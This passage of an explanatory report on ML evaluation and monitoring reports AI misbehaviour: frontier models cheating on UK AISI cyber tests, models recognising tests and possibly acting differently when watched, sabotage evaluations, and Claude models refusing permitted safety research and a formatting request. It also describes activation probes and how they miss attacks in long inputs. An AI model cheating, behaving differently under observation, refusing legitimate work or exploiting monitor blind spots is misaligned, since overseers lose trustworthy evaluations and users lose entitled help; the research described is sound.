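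Models that perform similarly don't necessarily work the same way. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared copies of a 14-million-parameter model as they learned to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. Their performance developed similarly, but the attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that mattered most were in different layers in different copies. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two models that each scored 60% but whose predictions overlapped in only 20% of cases. Two models that each answer 60% of the questions correctly must agree on at least 20% of them, so this is probably an extreme case.

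### Finding shortcuts in current models

Training 50 copies of one of today's largest models would cost too much, so researchers test whether a model relies on shortcuts by changing its input. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a medical image, then repeated the questions without the images. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6%, and that of GPT-4o, an older model, from 66.9% to 37.3%. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got 3.4%, mainly because it often refused to answer, which a doctor might well prefer.

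Later models show a similar pattern. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, when researchers withheld the images from six widely used benchmarks. Such results show that a shortcut exists, but not that a model relies on it when it is given the image.

Changing only the suspected cue gives better evidence. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 306 medical questions in which the right answer was longer or more specific than the wrong ones. When they edited the options to remove this difference but kept the image, the question and the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The edits may also have made the wrong options more plausible, which would account for some of the fall. Even so, part of the original score probably came from a cue unrelated to medicine.

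Training can raise a model's score while making it rely less on images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a model whose extra training used only text. On a pathology benchmark, it scored 56% with the correct images and 65% with images from other questions. With only 100 questions, chance may explain some of the gap, but the correct images clearly weren't helping.

Agents that can run commands have even more ways to earn a score without doing the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took shortcuts the rules banned. When AISI asked the models about these shortcuts afterwards, they described them as wrong in less than half of cases.

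### Why a pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk

Sometimes the data favour the wrong rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate. On one dataset it had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

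Another method in the project learned explicit rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. One rule it produced was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took this rule to the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

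So the rule described P(death | asthma, usual care), the share of asthma patients who die when hospitals treat them as usual. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs P(death | asthma, sent home), which is much higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home, while other patients have an 11% risk either way. The model would rank the asthma patients as the safest to send home, although they would be the most likely to die there.

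Testing did not reveal the problem, because hospitals had treated the test patients in the same way. The pattern would have stopped holding only when a hospital acted on the predictions and so changed the treatment that the model's accuracy depended on.

The team inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma rule too, because it was a more accurate model trained on the same data, but they never found the rule in the network. They could have repaired that one fault, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they didn't know what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for example, the network might have treated pregnancy as protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that they could see and change.

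Their caution looks reasonable in hindsight. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each score as a graph. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease. The researchers suspected that faster and more aggressive treatment explained these too, but they hadn't confirmed it.

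Retraining with a new seed wouldn't remove such a pattern. D'Amour and colleagues separate cases like this from underspecification because the most accurate model has to include the misleading association. But Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under normal care should use the association.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model may also do well because it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness whether or not the model mentions it. Suppose an AI agent has 1,000 chances to sabotage its user's work and takes none of them. It may have no tendency to sabotage, or it may have recognised the tests and would act differently in real use. Another 1,000 tests of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, since a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that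 nothing real is at stake.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones, which is one reason researchers disagree about how to interpret newer models' better conduct in tests. However, every model judged real conversations with one Claude model to be the most natural, so the choice of comparison transcripts could change the ranking, and Li and colleagues had to correct for this.

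A model that can recognise a test may still behave as usual in it, so these figures alone don't invalidate any result. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured how far awareness affected their own tests. They wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They tested GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 ran each test, playing the user and making up the results of tool calls. The scenarios varied in four ways:

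- **Motivation:** the aim of the research, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself or improving its mathematics.
- **Activity:** the work involved, such as generating training data or summarising experiments.
- **Replacement threat:** whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one.
- **Autonomy:** whether the model worked alone or with a user.

The researchers had a language model scan the transcripts for any mention of testing, and people reviewed what it flagged. They also asked the tested models directly, in some trials to pick which of two transcripts came from an evaluation, and in others to classify a session they had just been through.

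A model might become suspicious because its surroundings look fake or because its task is unusual. To separate these causes, the researchers took real sessions in which AISI staff had used Claude Code and ran the same tasks through their simulator. The Claude models could barely tell the simulated sessions from the real ones, and even the best, Opus 4.5 Preview, scored only 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios far more easily, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes. Better simulation had therefore removed most of the suspicion due to the surroundings, but not the suspicion due to the task.

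The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few sessions, but reviewers read a subset and judged every one a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often refused to help with the safety research, sometimes because they objected to its aim. Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 17.1% with it on, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5.

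When the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.5 Preview recognised the tests at least as well as Sonnet 4.5 did, so it may have been just as aware of them but mentioned its suspicions less often. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning. Other researchers look for unstated awareness in a model's activations.

The absence of sabotage is good evidence that a model doesn't sabotage research whenever it can, but weak evidence that it wouldn't do so when confident of not being caught, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge. They also argue that suspicion caused by the task may not matter much, because if real high-stakes research would make the model equally suspicious, its behaviour in the test still represents its behaviour in use. The argument is fair, but checking it would require records of such research from inside an AI company. There is better evidence that the refusals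 represent behaviour in use, because Sonnet 4.5 also refused two genuine requests from AISI's researchers, one of them for help with formatting text.

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, an April 2026 follow-up by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, added a test that puts a model into work where sabotage has already begun and checks whether the model continues it. This could reveal a willingness to sabotage that would stay hidden if the model had to start the sabotage itself.

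### Are reliable results enough?

The pneumonia team gave up some accuracy for a model they could read. The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine shouldn't make this trade as a general rule. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his case before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that patients got better justified both drugs. A less accurate model misjudges more patients, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless it brings a benefit that makes up for the errors. He adds that explanations have misled medicine before. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory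 was false.

The asthma case is only partly a counterexample. Grote (2023) notes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that London wants evidence about patients' health, preferably from randomised trials, and an AUC on past patients isn't that. Reading the rule exposed the fault before anyone was harmed. A trial could also have exposed it, but only by sending asthma patients home and counting how many died. If few patients had asthma, the trial's average result might even have looked good.

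Hatherley and colleagues reply that how much patients benefit from a prediction depends on what doctors do with it, as well as on its accuracy. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, especially if they have seen the algorithm make a mistake or find it opaque. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, an opaque model in 90%, and a readable model in 87%, but doctors follow the opaque model 30% of the time and the readable one 80% of the time. If they choose at random when to follow the advice, they will be right in 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 80 = 83% of cases with the opaque model and 0.8 × 87 + 0.2 × 80 = 85.6% with the readable one.

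With other figures the opaque model would do better, and a hospital could run a trial of both to find out which figures apply. The reply therefore gives a good reason to measure the right outcome, but it doesn't show that outcome evidence is insufficient. Making advice readable also doesn't guarantee that doctors will follow it. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial seldom fully followed the model's written comments, even on serious alerts.

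Hatherley and colleagues also doubt that readable models are always much less accurate. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that such models can match neural networks on structured data such as patient records. The pneumonia results support her claim, since the newer readable model was about as accurate as the best of the old networks. The claim is less convincing for images and free text, where, as Grote notes, deep networks account for most recent advances.

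Grote compares three approaches: explaining an opaque model after the fact, relying on demonstrated reliability, and building a model that people can interpret from the start. He objects to relying on demonstrated reliability mainly because the results of an AI trial transfer less well to new places than those of a drug trial. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many images impossible for it to grade.

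This is a strong objection to trusting results from elsewhere, but local testing would have revealed the lighting problem without any explanation of the model. Grote accepts that understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to work in new places. He also cites evidence that people miss faults even in simple models when given too much information. He prefers networks with some interpretable parts, and doubts that very simple models are practical for much of medicine.

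Outcome evidence alone is enough when conditions are stable, feedback is quick and the possible harm is limited. All three are usually true of the retailer's assistant. Next week's requests resemble this week's, most failures show up within seven days, and a typical mistake costs a refund. Staff can try a new prompt and withdraw it if results fall, without knowing how it works. In a courier strike, however, conditions would change, and staff would need to know whether the assistant checks the database.

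The pneumonia model failed on stability, because acting on its predictions would have changed the treatment that made them accurate. It also failed on harm, because its errors would have been revealed by patients' deaths. A model that recognises tests has a different problem with stability, since conditions change once the test ends. Measuring it in real use solves this for common, visible faults, but sabotage may be rare and hard to see. Even if staff check 10,000 real tasks and correctly find no sabotage, the upper end of the Wilson interval is still about one in 2,600. That rate might be tolerable for wrong refunds, but not for sabotage by an agent that could disable a company's safety checks.

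## Locating the source of a fall in performance

The retailer's resolution rate fell from 91% in March to 83% in June. Withdrawing a new prompt helps only if the prompt caused the fall, and many things could have changed in those three months. Staff can narrow down the possible causes by working out which requests, which part of the system and which dates account for the eight-point drop.

### Checks that come first

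The figure may have fallen because the measurement changed, even if the assistant did not get worse. For example, if the wait for repeat contacts was extended from seven days to fourteen, more requests would count as failures even with identical replies. Staff can check for this by recalculating the March figure with June's definition and code. They can check the labelling by adding a sample of March conversations, without dates, to June's batch. If June's reviewers pass 84% of the sample and March's reviewers passed 91%, stricter labelling explains most of the fall.

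A broken data feed is harder to spot, because it can look like a change in customers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may drop because subscribers are listening less, and then more of them probably will leave. It may also drop because the software fails to match some subscribers to their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros. Retraining the model might help in the first case, but the second requires repairing the data feed. A drift test on the inputs can't distinguish the two cases, but engineers can if they log whether each match succeeded, when the software last refreshed each table, and which version of the code produced each value. Similarly, the retailer could have caught its expired password by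 logging the age of every policy page the assistant retrieved.

The remaining possible causes are the model version and the serving software, which runs the model and returns its output. A supplier may change either without telling the retailer. Staff can send the assistant the same few hundred test requests every day. If it starts failing more of them, a change in customers' requests isn't the cause. Staff can also send the test requests straight to the supplier's model, without the retailer's prompt and tools. If those replies get worse too, the supplier has probably changed the model or the serving software.

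The timing of a fall also helps to locate its source. A sudden drop on one day suggests a software release. A slow decline suggests a change in customers or outdated policy pages, though a release that reaches users gradually also produces one.

### Finding the weak slices

If the measurement and the software pass these checks, the next step is to compare performance on slices, which are groups of similar requests. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach because a language model gets some requests wrong in any month, so reading individual failures won't locate the fall, and the overall score is too coarse. The retailer sorts its labelled requests into simple ones, such as tracking a parcel, and hard ones, such as a disputed refund. The assistant resolved 95% of simple requests in both months, but the share of hard requests it resolved fell from 75% to 65%. Hard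 requests also grew from 20% to 40% of the total.

Here the retailer guessed a useful way to divide the requests. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a tool called Slice Finder for when nobody knows where to look. A slice, in their tool, is a combination of feature values, such as "country is Germany and age is 20 to 30". The tool starts with broad slices and moves to narrower ones, comparing the model's loss (a number that grows with its errors) on each slice with its loss on all the other data. It reports a slice if the gap is statistically significant and also large, as measured by:

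effect size = √2 × (loss on slice − loss on the rest) / √(variance on slice + variance on the rest)

An effect size of 1 means that two groups' average losses are one standard deviation apart. Chung and colleagues measured effect sizes for a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. Its average loss was 0.35 overall but 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates. That is an effect size of 0.33, which falls between small (0.2) and medium (0.5) by the usual rule of thumb.

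This kind of search works only if the data include the feature that matters, and a customer's message has no field recording that the customer is angry about a second failed delivery. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes a later family of methods that group examples by a neural network's internal representation of them, so that messages with similar meanings end up in the same group. Someone then has to work out what the messages in a group have in common. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that the number of groups strongly affects their quality, but people often choose that number by rule of thumb.

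Muse and colleagues wrote a program for AI agents that fix software bugs. It searches for slices, which are groups of similar tasks on which the agent mostly succeeds or mostly fails. After a change to the prompt or model, engineers run a few tasks from each slice, and the program ranks the slices by how likely the agent's performance on them is to have fallen. Checking slices in this order found the worsened ones sooner than checking them in random order. The ranking relies on detailed logs of the agent's steps, which the retailer would need to keep for its own assistant.

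A gap between slices can also come from the choice of metric. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) tested a skin cancer detection model in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging. The model's accuracy differed significantly between patient groups, apparently because cancer was more common in some of them. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on how common the disease is, did not differ significantly. A second model, which reads chest X-rays, was tested at a single decision threshold. Its rates of correctly identifying patients with and without disease differed by racial group, but its AUC again did not differ significantly. The gap may therefore come from the threshold rather than from the model's ability to rank patients.

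### False alarms from testing many slices

Some slices will look weak by chance. Suppose the retailer tests eight slices, none of which has a real problem, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With 60 such slices, the retailer should expect three false alarms. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) makes this last calculation for the same reason.

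The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices flagged. Analysts start with each slice's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the slice were no different from the rest. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k / m, where m is the number of slices tested. They then flag the k slices with the smallest p-values. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the procedure to groups of people whom a model may serve badly.

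Suppose five of the retailer's 60 slices have p-values under 0.05: 0.0002, 0.0011, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03. Their limits are roughly 0.0008, 0.0017, 0.0025, 0.0033 and 0.0042, so the procedure flags only the first two. Sutariya and Petersen use the stricter Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm and would flag only the first. The looser procedure seems the better choice for a retailer, because a false alarm takes up only an afternoon of somebody's time.

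No correction helps an analyst who browses the results, picks the slice that looks worst and tests only that one on the same data. *SubROC* (2025) avoids this problem by searching for slices in one part of the data and testing them in the other. This leaves fewer examples for each step. A slice with 20 labelled requests already has a margin of error of around 13 percentage points, so halving the data may leave the retailer unable to confirm a real weakness.

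### Splitting the fall between mix and handling

Two things changed in the retailer's slices. Customers brought more hard requests, and the assistant resolved fewer of them. To see how much each contributed, staff can calculate the resolution rate for every combination of the two months:

| | March mix (80% simple, 20% hard) | June mix (60% simple, 40% hard) |
|---|---|---|
| March handling (95% and 75% resolved) | 91% | 87% |
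| June handling (95% and 65% resolved) | 89% | 83% |

If the calculation applies the change in the mix of requests first, the overall rate falls from 91% to 87%, and worse handling then lowers it to 83%, so each accounts for four points. If it applies the change in handling first, the rate falls to 89% and then to 83%, so handling accounts for two points and the mix for six. The split depends on the order because a ten-point fall on hard requests lowers the overall rate by two points when they are a fifth of all requests and by four when they are two fifths.

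Averaging the two orders gives five points for the mix and three for handling. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It treats the two factors alike, and its parts always add up to the whole fall. However, it doesn't measure how much a repair would help the retailer. With June's customers, getting hard requests back to 75% would raise the rate from 83% to 87%, a gain of four points rather than the three attributed to handling.

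The same calculation works for any average loss. Let p(x) be the share of inputs of kind x before the change and q(x) the share afterwards, and let a(x) and b(x) be the average loss on those inputs before and after. Summing over all kinds of input:

Σ q(x)b(x) − Σ p(x)a(x) = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] a(x) + Σ q(x) [b(x) − a(x)]

The first term on the right is the effect of the shift in inputs, and the second is the effect of the shift in how inputs relate to correct answers. The retailer's loss is its failure rate, which rose from 9% to 17%, and each term accounts for four points of the rise. Taking the shifts in the opposite order replaces a(x) with b(x) in the first term and q(x) with p(x) in the second. Most published methods assume that the model stays fixed, so b(x) differs from a(x) only because the correct answers have changed. For the retailer, the second term also includes the effect of any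 change to the assistant.

The formula needs a(x) for every kind of input that arrives later. If June brought questions about a product that didn't exist in March, the March data can't supply it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing a(x) and b(x) only on inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. They define a shared mix s(x), proportional to p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], and split the change into three:

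Σ [s(x) − p(x)] a(x) + Σ s(x) [b(x) − a(x)] + Σ [q(x) − s(x)] b(x)

The first part grows when familiar but difficult inputs become more common. The middle part is the change in how inputs relate to answers, and the last grows when the model does badly on inputs that were once rare or absent. For the retailer, the shared mix is 72% simple and 28% hard, and the parts are 1.6, 2.8 and 3.6 points. The first and last parts add up to 5.2 points for the mix, leaving 2.8 for handling, which is close to the Shapley split. Free text has no ready-made categories to count, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which period each input came from, and give most weight to the inputs whose period is hard to predict.

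One test of the method used a model that predicts whether people have jobs. The model was trained on data from West Virginia and was 70% accurate there, but 61% accurate in Maryland. It was deliberately not given people's education, which affects employment and differs between the states. The method correctly attributed 6.3 points of the fall to a change in the relation between inputs and answers, and about two points to a change in the inputs. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. A second test used a model trained only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to people of all ages. The method attributed 17.2 points, nearly the entire fall, to unfamiliar inputs.

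### Attributing the fall to causal mechanisms

Blaming a fall in performance on changed inputs is still vague if the model has 30 inputs. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the fall more finely with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable in the graph has a mechanism, the process that produces it from its direct causes, such as the way a patient's age and illness affect their blood pressure. They estimate how the loss would have changed if only some of the mechanisms had changed. Nobody has data from that hypothetical case, so they approximate it by taking cases from before the change and giving more weight to those that would be more common in it.

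With n mechanisms, and v(S) for the change in loss when only the mechanisms in the set S have changed, the Shapley value of mechanism i is:

Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of mechanisms in S. The result is the effect of changing mechanism i, averaged over all possible orders of changing the mechanisms. With two mechanisms, this is the average over two orders used in the retailer example. Ten mechanisms have about 3.6 million possible orders but only 1,024 sets. For larger numbers of mechanisms, the researchers use approximations.

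In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict deaths among intensive-care patients in the Midwest of the United States, then applied it to 250 patients in the South. They had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known difference. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366 (higher is worse). The attribution method being tested assigned 0.0108 of the rise, or 29.5%, to age. This shows that the method can detect a planted difference, but the researchers could not independently check that 29.5% was the right share. More persuasively, adding older Midwestern patients and retraining removed 36.6% of the drop in performance, and worked better than retraining on the two regions' data combined.

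The method assumes that the causal graph is correct, that the data include every variable in it, and that mechanisms can change independently. If a disease causes a symptom, a rise in the symptom may come from a rise in the disease. Reversing the arrow between them in the graph changes the attribution, even when the loss rises by the same amount. Observational data alone generally can't determine the arrow's direction.

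The method also needs overlapping data, meaning that anything the new mechanisms produce must also occur in the old data. If the Midwestern records had contained nobody over 80, no reweighting could have shown how the model treats such patients. Small datasets are a problem even when the data overlap. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) used scans of 53 multiple sclerosis patients on which seven people had marked the damage. When they trained a model on one person's markings and tested it on another's, differences in marking accounted for 7.4 points of the fall on average, and differences in the images for 1.6. But the spread around the first figure was ±8.9 points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair of annotators.

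### From a location to a cause

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) objects that the true causal graph is usually unknown. Its method, SHIFT, first tests whether performance has fallen unacceptably in any sizeable subgroup. If so, it tests whether a change in a few variables is enough to explain the fall.

Researchers applied SHIFT to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When the model moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients, its average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but it fell by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the second hospital's patients. One variable, the number of emergency visits, stood out in both the shift in inputs and the shift in how inputs relate to outcomes. This pattern may mean that a variable's meaning has changed, so the researchers checked how each hospital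 had extracted it and found that the methods differed. After they corrected the extraction, the shift in inputs no longer caused a significant fall in accuracy in any subgroup.

They used the statistics to decide which variable to examine, then found the cause by reading the extraction procedure and confirmed it by correcting the procedure and measuring again. Locating a fall in performance narrows the search for its cause but does not prove what the cause is. The retailer knows that the assistant handles hard requests worse than it did before, but not whether the cause is the May prompt, the policy pages, or a run of unusually difficult disputes within the "hard" slice. Running June's hard requests through both prompts would test whether the May prompt is responsible.

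A large fault can contribute little to a fall in performance. Leest and colleagues take old data with known outcomes and reproduce the current faults and the current mix of customers in it. They then undo one fault at a time to estimate how much each repair would improve performance. They tried this on 12 weeks of real subscription data with five simulated faults. In week 6, the software was failing to find many subscribers' profiles, but fixing this would have helped little, while correcting a table of payment types would have helped the most. By week 12, refreshing badly out-of-date listening data would have slightly lowered the model's F1 score. The method also missed a sharp fall in week 8 that none of the simulated faults had caused, and the researchers couldn't explain it.

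### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

The retailer's calculation assumes that staff can see the relevant slices. Anthropic's engineers couldn't at first, and *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why it took them weeks to find three bugs. In early August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, but the company couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. The programmer Simon Willison remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation.

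**Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Users who reached the wrong server tended to be sent back to it, so some had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September and finished extending the fix to Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud on 16 September.

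**Corrupted output.** On 25 August engineers introduced a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (pieces of text) that should almost never have appeared. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem affected three models but none of the versions that other companies hosted. Engineers identified the setting and reversed it on 2 September.

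The last fault, a compiler bug, had the longest history. To write each token, Claude calculates probabilities for the possible next tokens and picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They later found that some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the steps could rank different tokens first. In late August (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), they released code that fixed this mismatch, and they removed the workaround.

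The workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and settings. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers isolated it with a short program that triggered it. The same program gave correct results on ordinary processors, which showed that the fault was in the software for the TPUs. They then switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use.

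The evidence was stronger for some models than for others. Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5. It reversed the change for Opus 3 because users' complaints matched the symptoms. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list this step until 12 September. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

Anthropic's evaluations missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token doesn't always spoil the final answer. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Originally, 0.8% of requests were misrouted, so even if all of them had failed, the overall success rate would have dropped by less than a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 92% to 91.2%, a company would need to grade nearly 19,000 requests before the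 change and as many after it. Comparing requests by the type of server that handled them could have exposed the fault with far fewer graded requests.

Privacy rules also slowed the search, because engineers had limited access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to the servers. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the live system, and better tools for investigating complaints.

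### The same pattern in 2026

The fall in Claude Code's performance in spring 2026 also came from three overlapping changes, this time in the product built around the model. Fortune (2026) reported that angry users had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

Anthropic quickly established that the fault didn't affect the interface through which developers use its models directly, or the software that runs the models, so its engineers could concentrate on what Claude Code added. They still took over a week to find and confirm the bug that kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning after an idle period. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One was running only inside the company. The other changed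 how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

The bug probably also explains customers' complaints that they were using up their allowances too fast. Claude Code normally saves money by reusing text it has already processed, and deleting the reasoning meant it had to process more text again. Anthropic believes this is why allowances ran out, but it doesn't report a test that separates this effect from others. It has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public, which should make it harder for bugs to go unnoticed because of an internal experiment.

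## Monitors that read a model's internal activity

The methods described so far mainly use a system's inputs and outputs. The model computes a huge quantity of numbers while turning a customer's message into a reply, and a monitor can use them directly.

A language model processes text as tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token and passes it to the next layer. These lists are the model's activations. Nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers, but together they carry information about the text so far and what the model is likely to write next. Only whoever runs the model can record its activations, so the retailer would have to rely on its supplier or run its own model.

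### Building a probe

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. Suppose the supplier wants a warning when the assistant is about to refuse a refund that it should grant. Its engineers could build a probe as follows:

1. They collect 2,000 past conversations and label each one according to whether the assistant wrongly refused a refund.
2. They run the conversations through the model again and record the activations, h, at one layer just before the reply begins.
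3. They fit the formula p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).
4. They choose a threshold for p, using labelled conversations that they left out of the fitting.
5. They run the probe on live traffic, and it raises an alarm whenever p is above the threshold.

In the formula, w contains one weight for each number in h. The term w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Adding the constant b gives a total, which the sigmoid turns into p, a value between 0 and 1. If h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and p would be about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would not raise an alarm.

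Fitting means choosing w and b to make the following sum as small as possible, where y is 1 for a wrongful refusal and 0 otherwise:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The sum grows fastest when the probe is confident and wrong.

This kind of probe only adds up evidence, so it can't express some rules. *GateWatch* (2026), which presents a method for running many monitors at once, gives the example of a decision that depends on exactly one of two concepts being present. The retailer has such a rule, because a refund decision is wrong when exactly one of "eligible" and "granted" is true, meaning that an eligible customer gets no refund or an ineligible customer gets one. A small neural network can learn the rule, but its decisions are harder to interpret.

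Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations to write its reply. A second model acting as a judge has to process the whole conversation again, which can double the compute if the judge is as capable as the model it monitors. But most software for recording activations was built for research and doesn't work inside the programs that serve live traffic. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library that works inside them, and it can run a probe in two ways. An inline probe runs as part of writing the reply and can stop it before the next token, but it delays the reply, and the operator must decide whether to let the reply continue if the probe takes too long. A probe that runs in parallel with the reply causes no delay, but the customer may already have received some of the reply by the time the probe flags it.

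### One score from many tokens

A conversation contains many tokens, and each has its own activations, so the probe has to combine many scores into one decision. This step is called pooling, and the simplest version takes the average. Suppose 20 tokens of a conversation concern a refund and score 5 each, while every other token scores −1. In a conversation of 40 tokens, the average is 2. In one of 10,000 tokens, it is −0.99, almost the same as if nobody had mentioned a refund. A probe that averages every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result would give 5 in both cases if the 20 tokens are consecutive.

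Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on activations from one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used only short inputs for training because inputs of up to a million tokens need so much memory. They then tested the probes on both short and long inputs, and compared them with a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge given the same text.

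| Monitor | False alarms on short ordinary requests | Missed attacks, short inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs | Missed attacks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
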